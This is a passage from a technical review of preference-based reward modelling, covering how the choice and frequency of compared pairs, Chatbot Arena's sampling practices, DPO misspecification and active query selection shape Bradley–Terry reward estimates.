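A total over all responses can hide one badly measured gap. Li and colleagues bound the largest error in any score, but their bound includes the ratio of the most-compared response's number of opponents to the least-compared one's, so it becomes loose for uneven data. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, removed that ratio in October 2026 and gave each pair its own bound. With high probability, the error in the gap between i and j is at most of the order

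√(R_ij log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

where the Laplacian now contains numbers of comparisons instead of shares. The result requires the true scores to stay within a bounded range and λ₂ to grow faster than (log n)².

R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j, a concept borrowed from electrical circuits. Each compared pair is treated as a wire whose resistance is 1 divided by its number of comparisons. If a team compares i with k 100 times and k with j 100 times, the two wires in series have a resistance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50. When the responses are close in quality, this indirect evidence about i and j is worth 50 direct comparisons. Adding 50 direct comparisons of i and j would add a parallel wire and halve the resistance. A team can calculate R_ij for every pair before collecting any data to find the gaps that its design will measure worst.

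Han and colleagues tested the theory on 124,005 professional tennis matches between 1,076 players, who each played between 21 and 1,503 matches. They fitted Bradley–Terry to the real results, then simulated new results using the fitted scores as the true scores. Errors rose with the square root of the resistance. For nine selected pairs, 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in scores 93.6% to 96.4% of the time, although four of the pairs had never met. Indirect evidence works well here because the simulated results follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

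They also found a problem with heavily compared items. In a simulated graph of 8,192 items, they gave 20 items many more opponents. The average error in the gaps among those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but the confidence intervals contained the true gaps much less often than they should have. The intervals for these pairs had become so narrow that a small bias in the fit mattered. A leaderboard that shows its most popular models far more often than the rest could have the same problem with its intervals.

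### A precise estimate of the wrong gap

The second design in the table, which compares each of five responses with each of five others, is almost as precise as the complete graph. A dataset has this design when a developer always pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model. But it never compares two strong answers, which are what a trained model will mostly choose between. Their learned order depends entirely on how each does against weak answers, and if Bradley–Terry is false, it can differ from the order a direct comparison would give. In the three-response example, the second team learned a gap of 1.237 this way, when a direct comparison would have given −0.008.

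When the model is false, the scores measure different things depending on the comparison graph. In a star, each response's score is its log-odds against the central response, which is reasonable if that is the response the team wants to beat. In a complete graph with equal frequencies, responses are ranked by their Borda scores. In a path, the estimated difference between two distant responses is the sum of the margins between neighbours, which is rarely what a team would want to know about them.

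The graphs also differ in how well they can reveal misspecification. Linking n responses takes n − 1 pairs, and the model can always fit those pairs alone exactly. Each further pair closes a loop and adds one independent check on the model. With ten responses, a path or a star therefore has no checks, a ring has one, the Petersen graph has six and the complete graph has 36.

Comparing each of five strong answers with each of five weak ones gives 16 checks, but every loop of comparisons alternates between the two groups. The checks can show that strong answers do unexpectedly well against particular weak ones, but not how people choose between two strong answers.

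### When the two responses are not independent draws

The link between the fit and the Borda order depends on drawing the two responses in each comparison independently. In many pipelines, the choice of one response depends on the other. For example, if a laboratory tests each new version of a model only against the previous version, the comparisons form a path. A leaderboard may also match models of similar strength more often.

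Gölz and colleagues prove that pairing of this kind can do unlimited damage. They keep the choice rule from their example with a dominant response, where s measures how decisively people choose, but use three equally common types of people. Everyone values the first response at 1/3. To build the next response, they take the type that values the current one most, cut that type's value to zero, and raise the value for each of the other two types by a little less than half the amount cut. Two of the three types prefer the new response, and it wins slightly more than half of all comparisons with the old one, but its total value is lower. Repeating the step gives a chain in which each response beats the one before it and is worth less on average.

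Taking s = 5 and stopping after five responses gives:

| Response | Average value | Fitted score, neighbours only | Average win rate against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.333 | 0.00 | 54.6% |
| a2 | 0.325 | 0.04 | 53.7% |
| a3 | 0.305 | 0.13 | 50.3% |
| a4 | 0.265 | 0.33 | 47.2% |
| a5 | 0.244 | 0.43 | 44.2% |

A team that compares only neighbours ranks the responses in exactly the wrong order. Its reward predicts that a5 beats a1 61% of the time, but the true figure is 41%. A team that compares all ten pairs equally often gets the order right, because the fit follows the last column.

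As the chain grows longer, the average value of its last response approaches zero. If almost all comparisons are between neighbours, that response still has the highest fitted reward, and a model trained without a limit on how far it can move will always produce it. The best available response can therefore be better than this one by an arbitrarily large factor, for any value of s. With independent draws, and still no limit on how far the model can move, Gölz and colleagues prove that the factor can't exceed about 6.4 when s = 5.

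This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that real preferences rotate so neatly. The four steps from a1 to a5 lose only about a quarter of the value. But the conditions that produce the decline are ordinary. Each new version pleases two groups of users at the expense of a third, and people compare it only with its predecessor. An occasional comparison with a much older version would reveal the decline, if the fit gives that comparison enough weight.

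### Uneven sampling on Chatbot Arena

Gölz and colleagues suggest that correlated pairs could matter on Chatbot Arena, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined the site's practices using about two million votes and 243 public models from January 2024 to April 2025. Some of them work at Cohere, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models on the site seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

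They found that on some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The site had also retired 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, though its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

Showing some models more often than others makes their scores more precise. A model with a tenth as many votes as another has roughly three times the uncertainty. This imbalance alone doesn't bias the fit if the statistical model is correctly specified. If it is misspecified, the ranking shifts towards models that do well against the frequently shown ones, because those are the most common opponents.

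Retiring models can do more harm, because old and new models are then linked only through the models that remain. Singh and colleagues argue that this can violate the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry fit and make the rankings unreliable. A change in what users ask is enough to distort the rankings. Suppose voters at first ask only for conversation, and model A leads model B by 1 point, so A wins 73% of the time. A then retires. Later, half the prompts are about coding, and a new model C matches B at conversation but leads it by 1 point at coding. C beats B 62% of the time overall, which the fit treats as a gap of 0.47 points. The leaderboard puts A first at 1.00, C second at 0.47 and B last at zero.

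But suppose A was always 1 point worse than B at coding. On the current mix of prompts, users would choose A over C only 43% of the time, while the leaderboard implies 63%. This error occurs even though Bradley–Terry holds exactly for each kind of prompt, and more votes would not fix it. The comparison graph is a path from A through B to C, so it has no loop that could reveal the error. If B had been retired along with A, before C arrived, the votes would provide no information about how A compares with C.

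The site's operators publicly disputed the paper, saying it contained factual errors and flawed simulations. Some of its figures depend on how models are grouped. Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, but adding open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%. The operators had published a policy in December 2024 that promised a consistent sampling rate, though Singh and colleagues say they continued to see disparities afterwards. None of this settles whether any company was favoured, but the weakness in the graph doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A leaderboard can fix it by keeping a few old models in circulation and comparing each new model with them.

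### Spreading a small budget

If every comparison costs the same, a team with hundreds of comparisons for one set of candidates has little reason not to compare every pair (the complete graph). Drawing pairs uniformly at random is a simple way to approximate this. With a small budget, however, random drawing can leave some responses out. Fifteen random comparisons among ten responses miss at least one response about 32% of the time, while the Petersen graph also uses 15 comparisons and includes each response in three of them.

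The team also shouldn't leave out the most important comparisons for the sake of precision. Before settling on a sparse graph, it should list the responses that the trained model is likely to choose between and make sure annotators compare them directly. It should also include some pairs that a matching rule would never produce, such as a new response against a much older one, or two answers from the same strong model. These comparisons may add less precision than a more even design would, but they measure gaps between responses that the team would otherwise have to infer from the reward model.

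## Allowing for reward models that share parameters across responses

Most of the calculations so far have given each response its own free score. A reward model for language can't do this, because annotators see most responses only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a dataset with N responses usually has only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. By contrast, they report 1.7 million votes on 130 models for Chatbot Arena, or about 26,000 comparisons per model.

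Annotators also compare only responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph of a typical dataset has thousands of separate pieces, each with two responses joined by a line. If each response had its own free score, no finite scores would fit such data best, and a new response would have no score. A reward model can score new responses only because it uses the same parameters to compute every score.

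### How shared parameters link comparisons

The simplest case is a linear reward. The developer turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

r = b_1 φ_1 + b_2 φ_2 + … + b_d φ_d.

The features φ differ between responses, but all responses share the weights b. Fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two embeddings in each comparison. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall and compare it to predicting a new sports team's performance from its line-up.

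At the minimum of the loss, there is now one equation for each weight instead of one for each response:

Σ w_ij [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij] (φ_ik − φ_jk) = 0,

where φ_ik is feature k of response i and the sum covers every compared pair in every prompt. In a table of free scores, errors can cancel only between pairs that have a response in common. Here, an error on a coding question can cancel an error on a request for a poem.

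Suppose length is the only feature, and one answer in every pair is one unit longer than the other. People choose the longer answer 70% of the time for coding questions and 40% of the time for casual chat. Each prompt has one pair, so a table with a separate score for each answer could match both rates exactly. With a single shared weight b, the equation reduces to σ(b) being equal to the overall win rate of longer answers. If half the prompts are about coding, that rate is 55% and b is 0.20. If 80% are chat, the rate is 46% and b is −0.16, so the reward favours shorter answers to coding questions too. b changes sign when chat makes up two-thirds of the prompts.

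This arithmetic does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues tried comparing responses to different prompts, using 40,000 comparisons labeled by an existing reward model with added noise. They used each fitted reward to pick the best of 500 responses. Rewards learned from cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those learned from same-prompt pairs, especially when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality and comparing them gave little information. But the simulated annotator scored every response on one scale. A person asked whether a good poem is better than a correct proof may have no stable answer, or may prefer one of the prompts.

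They also trained a classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison without seeing the other response. It did better than Bradley–Terry when many labels were wrong, but worse when fewer than about 10% were. Such a classifier estimates each response's win rate against the responses it was compared with. These win rates give the Borda order if both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. If a matching rule instead pairs responses of similar quality, every win rate is close to one half.

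### The connectivity degree

The algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph is zero for a dataset made of separate pairs, so it is no help here. Pukdee and colleagues define a replacement that takes the shared parameters into account. Pick any two rewards f and g that the model could learn, and write Δf for the gap that f assigns to a compared pair. The connectivity degree is the smallest possible value of

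(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test responses),

with the variance taken within each prompt and then averaged. If this ratio is close to zero, two rewards exist that nearly agree on everything the annotators compared and disagree widely about the test responses. The training data can't tell them apart.

When the reward model is a table of n free scores on one prompt, f − g can be any vector v. The numerator is then vᵀGv, where G is the graph Laplacian. If every response is equally likely in the test, the denominator is Σv_i²/n once v has mean zero. The smallest ratio is therefore n times the algebraic connectivity, which for ten responses is 2.2 for the complete graph and 0.11 for the path.

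For a linear reward, f − g is also a linear reward, with weights b. The ratio becomes bᵀΣ_P b / bᵀΣ_Q b, where Σ_P averages the products of feature differences over the training pairs and Σ_Q is the covariance of the features among test responses. Its minimum over b is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2). If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, the minimum is the lowest of the ratios for the separate features. Discarding pairs of very unequal length, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did, lowers the ratio for length. Reducing the typical difference in length to a third reduces that ratio to a ninth.

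Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the model can learn the true reward, the average squared error in the reward gaps between test responses is at most C/λ_conn, up to a constant. Here λ_conn is the connectivity degree, and C falls with more data and rises with the flexibility of the model. The number of pairs the model puts in the wrong order also depends on the margin, the size of the true gap. For example, an error of 0.5 can reverse a gap of 0.3 but not a gap of 2.

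A simulation with 16 items drew the rejected response with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is the true score. With α = 0, all items were equally likely and the connectivity degree was 3.3. It fell to 0.006 with α = 16, which concentrated the comparisons on the best items, and to 0.03 with α = −16, which concentrated them on the worst. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the sampling distribution to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only if the gaps between true scores were large enough to learn.

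### Four datasets and one test

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and trained linear rewards on embeddings from a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. They tested every reward on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled by a strong reward model. The margin here is the size of the gaps in the fitted reward.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
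|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Pairs in the two safety datasets therefore contain less of the variation that the test depends on, and these datasets have the lowest connectivity and accuracy. SHP, which comes from Reddit, has the highest connectivity, so even the direction it covers worst is covered relatively well. Pukdee and colleagues say it ranks second in accuracy because its margins are the smallest of the four, and an error of a given size reverses more pairs when margins are small.

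This explanation is plausible, but four datasets can't establish it. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. The two safety datasets don't fit the pattern. HH-RLHF has higher connectivity and a larger margin than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, though the difference in accuracy is within the noise. The margins are also hard to interpret. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 9 means the higher-scoring response has a 99.99% chance of being preferred, yet these rewards get 18% to 26% of the test pairs wrong. Their margins therefore reflect the fit's overconfidence at least as much as the strength of people's preferences.

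For a fixed set of test pairs, Pukdee and colleagues replace the variance in the denominator of connectivity with the average of (Δf − Δg)² over those pairs. If training and test pairs come from the same distribution, the ratio should be exactly 1, but UltraFeedback's value is about 0.0009. They don't explain this discrepancy. Part of the reason may be that an embedding with thousands of dimensions always has some direction that 10,000 pairs hardly cover. The connectivity values are better for comparing datasets of equal size than as absolute measurements.

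Still, a team can calculate the measure before paying for labels, because it depends on the responses and the pairs being compared but not on anyone's choices. If connectivity is poor for linear rewards, it can't be better for a class that includes every linear reward, because the minimum is then taken over more pairs of rewards.

### A reversal when everyone agrees

In the earlier three-response examples, pair frequencies mattered because people disagreed in ways that no reward could match. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that frequencies can matter even if all the choices come from a single Bradley–Terry reward. It proves that DPO is then a weighted projection onto the rewards the language model can express. A model with too few adjustable parameters can't express the true reward.

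Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best and response 3 the worst. The language model has one adjustable number, θ, and writes the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each has a probability of one third. DPO's log-ratio reward is therefore (βθ, −βθ, 0) plus a constant. Writing t for βθ, the possible rewards are

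(t, −t, 0).

Raising response 1's score therefore lowers response 2's by the same amount, and response 3's score is always halfway between the two. Since response 3 should come last, no value of t gives the right order.

The true rewards imply that response 1 beats response 2 with probability σ(−1) = 0.269, response 1 beats response 3 with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability σ(2) = 0.881. If n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, the slope of the loss in t is

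2n_12[σ(2t) − 0.269] + n_13[σ(t) − 0.731] − n_23[σ(−t) − 0.881].

At t = 0, every σ equals one half and the slope of the loss is 0.462n_12 − 0.231n_13 + 0.381n_23. The loss is convex, so the best t is positive whenever this slope is negative. Only the comparisons between responses 1 and 3 contribute a negative term. People prefer response 1 to response 3, and the model can fit that preference only with a positive t, which also ranks response 2 last. If the other two pairs have equal counts, the reversal happens once responses 1 and 3 are compared more than 3.65 times as often as either of those pairs.

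Gopalan and colleagues solved the example for two sets of comparison counts. In the lopsided design, responses 1 and 3 are compared 50 times and each of the other pairs is compared 5 times. In the balanced design, each pair is compared 10 times.

| | Truth | Lopsided design | Balanced design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best t | – | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| Response 1 beats 2 | 27% | 69% | 30% |
| Response 1 beats 3 | 73% | 60% | 39% |
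| Response 2 beats 3 | 88% | 40% | 61% |
| Model's probability of response 2 | – | 21% | 48% |
| Average true reward | – | 1.90 | 2.17 |

The untrained model's average reward is 2.00, so training on the lopsided data makes the model worse. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses exact choice probabilities. The starting model writes all three responses equally often, so the failure does not come from a gap in coverage either. With the balanced design, the learned reward ranks the best response first but ranks response 3 above response 1.

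The cause is the limited set of rewards that DPO can choose from. A separate reward model with three free scores would recover the gaps between the scores (2, 3, 1) from either design. Reinforcement learning with that reward would move even this one-parameter language model in the right direction. DPO uses the same parameter to describe people's preferences and to produce responses, so limiting what the model can write also limits what it can learn about preferences.

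Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis covers large values of β, which keep the trained model close enough to its starting point that a linear approximation to its reward is accurate. The reversal doesn't need a large β, because the score gaps in this example are exactly proportional to θ. The table uses β = 1, and another β would change θ but not t. For a neural network with β = 0.1, the approximation may be poor and the general results might not hold.

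### How AuxDPO adds freedom

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an adjustable offset δ. The fit uses the model's reward plus these offsets, so it can match preferences the model alone can't express. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the data, and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, would not change where reinforcement learning moves the model.

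In the example, the permitted offsets have the form (u, u, v), with the same value for responses 1 and 2. The combined reward is (t + u, −t + u, v). The gap between responses 1 and 2 is still 2t, and u and v can be fitted to the comparisons with response 3. The true gap is −1, so t = −0.5 under both designs. The average true reward is then 2.20, slightly higher than DPO achieves on balanced data.

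AuxDPO matches reinforcement learning only as closely as the approximation holds. At β = 1, maximising the true reward minus the usual penalty gives θ of about −1.0, twice as far from the start as AuxDPO. At β = 10, the results are close, with θ at −0.053 for reinforcement learning and −0.050 for AuxDPO.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. For example, after training on UltraFeedback, the largest model correctly answered 39% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 27% after DPO and 25% before any training. The advantage was particularly large when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if limited capacity were the problem.

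But these tests didn't vary the pair frequencies, so they don't show that AuxDPO did better because it removed the dependence on them. The theory also doesn't fit large models well. A model with many more parameters than the dataset has responses can usually adjust the score of each training response separately, at least for small changes, and in that case no nonzero offset meets the restriction exactly. The version for large models enforces the restriction only loosely, one batch at a time, and includes a term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. The offsets may help there for some reason other than the one the theory gives.

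### What changes with a large reward model

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the error that comes from a limited network from the error that no network can remove. They measure the second kind with triangle-curl, which is the average, over independent draws of three responses, of the squared sum of the log-odds of 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds, because a zero sum is the product rule in logarithms. They prove that the expected loss of the best possible reward exceeds that of a model that predicts each pair freely by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. In the earlier example where two types of annotator disagreed, with all three pairs equally common, this bound is 0.022 per comparison of two different responses, and the actual excess is 0.017.

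In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the triangle-curl is zero, so a large enough model would remove all of the error and the reward would no longer depend on the frequencies. Where people disagree, a larger model doesn't change the triangle-curl, and the reward still depends on the frequencies.

Wills and colleagues prove that the error from limited capacity shrinks as the network grows, but their bound falls at best roughly as (depth × width)^(−4/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, halving the bound would take a network 2^250 times as large. Real networks do far better than this, so a developer can't use the theorem to judge when the capacity error is small enough to ignore.

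Matching the training pairs is also easier for a large network than scoring new responses well. If the network can give any score to any response, its connectivity degree is zero whenever the test includes a response that the annotators never compared, because two rewards can agree on all the training data and differ on that response. Scores for new responses then depend on how the network generalises. Developers stop training early, which keeps the network from fitting every pair and makes it behave more like a limited one.

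In the length example, a large network can learn that people want longer answers to coding questions and shorter ones in chat, but only if it sees enough coding comparisons. If these make up 1% of the data, the network may apply what it learned from chat to coding as well. Adding coding pairs would then change the reward even though nobody's preferences had changed. Unlike the effect of disagreement, this effect should fade as the number of coding pairs grows, whatever their share of the data.

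The experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest to testing the choice of pairs with a flexible reward. For each prompt, they generated ten responses and compared either the two of middling quality or the best and the worst. Rewards trained on the middle pairs often failed to pick better responses, while those trained on the extremes did much better. However, they used small models on fixed embeddings. The middle pairs were also harder to judge, so noisier labels could explain much of the difference.

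The risk from limited capacity is therefore greatest for linear rewards on fixed embeddings and for DPO with a small adapter. Teams using either should expect pair frequencies to matter even if their annotators agree. The risk is smaller for teams that train all the parameters of a large reward model, but they should check that, within each important kind of prompt, their pairs cover the differences the model will have to score, such as length, correctness and tone.

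## Selecting queries actively

Active query selection means using the answers received so far to choose the next pair to ask about. A team fits a reward model to its first few hundred comparisons, uses it to find the candidate pairs that look most useful, asks annotators about those, then refits and repeats. This can save labels, because many comparisons between randomly drawn responses have an obvious winner or repeat what the model has already learned. But the selection rule also determines how often each pair is compared, so under misspecification it affects what the reward converges to.

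### How the main rules choose a pair

The simplest rule is to compute σ(r_i − r_j) for every candidate pair and query the pair whose value is closest to 50%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this rule, called uncertainty sampling, as a common approach. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the same intuition, that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous.

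The trouble is that a prediction of 50% can mean that the model hasn't learned which response people prefer, or that it has learned that people are evenly divided. In the second case another answer is nearly worthless. Expected information gain tells the two apart by keeping many plausible rewards instead of one. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use it to teach robots from people's choices between movements. For each pair, the rule takes these steps:

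- Compute the choice probability under each plausible reward.
- Average those probabilities and take the entropy of the average, which measures how uncertain the answer is.
- Take the entropy under each reward separately and average these, which gives the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known.
- Subtract the second figure from the first, and ask about the pair with the largest difference.

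Suppose two rewards are equally plausible. For one pair, both predict an even split, so the answer has 1 bit of entropy whichever reward is correct, and the expected information gain is zero. For another pair, one reward predicts a 90% chance that the first option is preferred, and the other predicts 10%. The average is again 50%, which gives 1 bit of entropy, but the entropy would be only 0.47 bits if we knew which reward was correct, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. The closest-split rule can't distinguish these pairs because both average 50%.

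Teams usually send queries in batches, but the pairs with the highest individual gains may all provide nearly the same information. Biyik and colleagues therefore choose batches that are diverse as well as informative.

Optimal design chooses comparisons that make the estimates of all the reward's parameters as precise as possible. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed answers changes as the parameters change. One comparison with predicted probability q carries q(1 − q) units of information about the score gap, which is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and 0.09 when q is 0.9. If the reward is linear and x is the difference between the two responses' features, the comparison contributes the matrix q(1 − q)xxᵀ. Adding these matrices over all comparisons gives M, whose inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A D-optimal design maximises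 the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of M's inverse, which is the total variance of the estimated weights under this approximation.

For example, suppose a team makes 100 comparisons, all close to even, and each varies either length or politeness by one unit. The determinant is n_1n_2/16, where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of comparisons of each kind. It is about 156 if the comparisons are split 50/50 between the two kinds, about 56 if they are split 90/10, and zero if they all vary length. The closest-split rule could produce any of these mixes because it ignores how the two responses differ.

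### How many labels selection saves

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on fewer than 20,000 choices and matched a baseline that used 200,000. For each prompt, their method samples 16 responses from the current model and predicts the choice between each pair with an ensemble of 100 small networks. It then queries the pair on which those predictions vary most. It updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts.

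The baseline draws all its pairs from the starting model and fits the reward once, so the tenfold saving reflects both active selection and continual updating. A version that updated continually but picked two of the 16 responses at random did much better than the baseline. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this relies on extending the baseline's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they tested. A larger reward model simulated every choice using Bradley–Terry, so the experiment did not test how selection interacts with disagreement between annotators.

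Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several rules on the same prompts. They generated candidates with 30 language models and had another model judge them. Gains below are over the untrained starting model, on scales from 0 to 1:

| How the rule picks a pair | Average benchmark gain after DPO | Gain on a reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
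| Most uncertain prediction (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best against worst, after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. InfoMax was therefore worse than random selection for DPO and not clearly better for reward modelling. The successful active rules chose pairs that probably had a clear winner, which the closest-split rule would avoid. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 random ones, but reward modelling needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset. The method reduces only the labelling, since all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

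Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using a rule that picks prompts on which the model's responses vary a lot and then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. Each round of querying and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Under one judge, random selection cut that model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left the score almost unchanged.

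The candidate pools may explain part of the conflict. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models, whereas Oh and colleagues chose among several responses from the model in training, which are more alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also sampled from a single model, though they used a different selection rule and baseline. A team considering active selection should therefore compare it with choosing random pairs from the same candidates, under the same training schedule.

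### What the rule does to the estimate

The weighted projection that Pukdee and colleagues describe applies to active data too, with weights set by the selection rule.

In the three-response example, people split almost evenly between y1 and y2, while 85.7% prefer y1 to y3 and 63.4% prefer y2 to y3. Suppose a team makes 100 comparisons of each pair and then always asks about the pair with the closest predicted split. The first fit predicts that y1 beats y2 57.9% of the time, and both other predictions are above 70%, so the team compares y1 with y2. The new answers bring that prediction closer to 50%, so the team keeps comparing the same pair indefinitely.

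| Comparisons so far | r_1 − r_2 | Odds of y1 over y2 after training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | +0.319 | 24 to 1 |
| 400 | +0.180 | 6.1 to 1 |
| 1,200 | +0.035 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10,200 | −0.004 | 0.96 to 1 |

The last column assumes β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes both responses equally often. The order changes after about 5,470 comparisons, so the learned order depends on when the team stops, even though people's preferences have not changed. These figures use the true choice probabilities, and noise in a real run would considerably shift the point where the order changes.

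The starting data can matter even more. Suppose the team begins with comparisons of only two pairs, y1 against y3 and y2 against y3. The first fit predicts 77.5% for y1 over y2, 85.7% for y1 over y3 and 63.4% for y2 over y3. The prediction closest to 50% is for y2 against y3, so the rule selects that pair. The fit already matches it exactly, so further answers don't change the predictions, and the rule keeps selecting the same pair forever. The team never tests the wrong prediction for y1 against y2, and the gap between their rewards stays at 1.237.

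A D-optimal rule works better here, because repeated questions about one pair soon add less to the determinant than questions about another. If the team keeps updating the design as it refits, the shares settle at about 38% for y1 against y2, 28% for y1 against y3 and 34% for y2 against y3, and the gap settles at 0.27, compared with 0.32 under equal shares. The D-optimal result still reflects which comparisons are statistically efficient instead of a decision about which ones matter.

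### Earlier simulations of active learning bias

Statisticians knew of this problem before anyone applied active selection to language models. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied designs that maximise expected information gain. By their definition, active learning bias occurs when a model trained on selected data predicts the target population worse, on average, than the best model of the same class.

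Their simplest experiments fitted polynomials. Active selection reached the best fit sooner than random sampling when the true curve and the model were both quadratic, but it predicted worse than random sampling when the model was a straight line. This happened because the most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends of its range. If the truth is y = x² between 0 and 1, measurements at the ends give the line y = x, which is too high everywhere in between and has an average squared error six times that of the best line.

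In this linear setting, the best inputs depend on the model and its prior but not on the answers, so the bias can occur even when earlier answers don't affect which questions are asked later. It can arise whenever the sample is unrepresentative and the model is wrong.

Sloman and colleagues then simulated people choosing between a gamble and no change. Each of the 200 gambles had a possible gain and a possible loss, and each simulated person answered 100 questions. The fitted model assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. When the simulated people obeyed that theory, the model learned their preferences faster with active selection than with random selection. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people can distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, the model predicted their choices less well with active selection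 than with random selection. The bias tended to grow as the model became more misspecified.

The bias fell when the model assumed noisier choices. In the polynomial experiments, it fell almost as much when Sloman and colleagues kept the inputs selected by the model that assumed less noise. The benefit therefore came mainly from less confident predictions rather than better-chosen inputs.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) asked whether selecting queries actively helps with judgements such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. For each setting, they simulated 50 people, who each made 5 to 50 comparisons between cases with 3 to 15 features. The learner modelled each person as adding up weighted features. They chose questions at random, by a closest-split rule or by an information-gain rule, and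 tested each method on 1,000 new comparisons.

When the simulated people used decision trees instead of weighted sums and there were few features, both active rules did about as well as random questions or worse. With many features, the information-gain rule did slightly better after 30 questions. When people used features that the learner couldn't see, the advantage of active selection shrank as more features were missing. But both active rules could still beat random questions if the learner's model was only mildly wrong, with people combining just a few pairs of features in ways it ignored.

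In some simulations, a person's preference weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. The information-gain rule usually recovered with five features, but with ten features and a late change, both active rules often did no better than random selection because they had chosen questions using answers that no longer applied.

The results on noise are the most relevant to preference data. Information gain kept its advantage when a person had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes on close decisions. When the simulation drew new weights for every question, both active rules did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level. A dataset in which each question goes to a different annotator resembles this second case. This suggests that disagreement among annotators can remove the savings even before there is enough data for the bias to matter.

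### Selection can expose a judge's bias

When a language model provides the labels, selection can also disturb a balance among the judge's mistakes. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show how. Let Z be a comparison, X(Z) the difference between its two responses' features, and δ(Z) the judge's choice probability minus people's. The average of δ(Z)X(Z) measures how hard the judge's errors push the fitted weights away from the human ones. Write b_ν for this average under a reference distribution ν, and b_ξ for the average under the selected distribution ξ. Then

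b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω(Z) − 1) δ(Z) X(Z)],

where ω(Z) is the factor by which selection makes Z more or less common.

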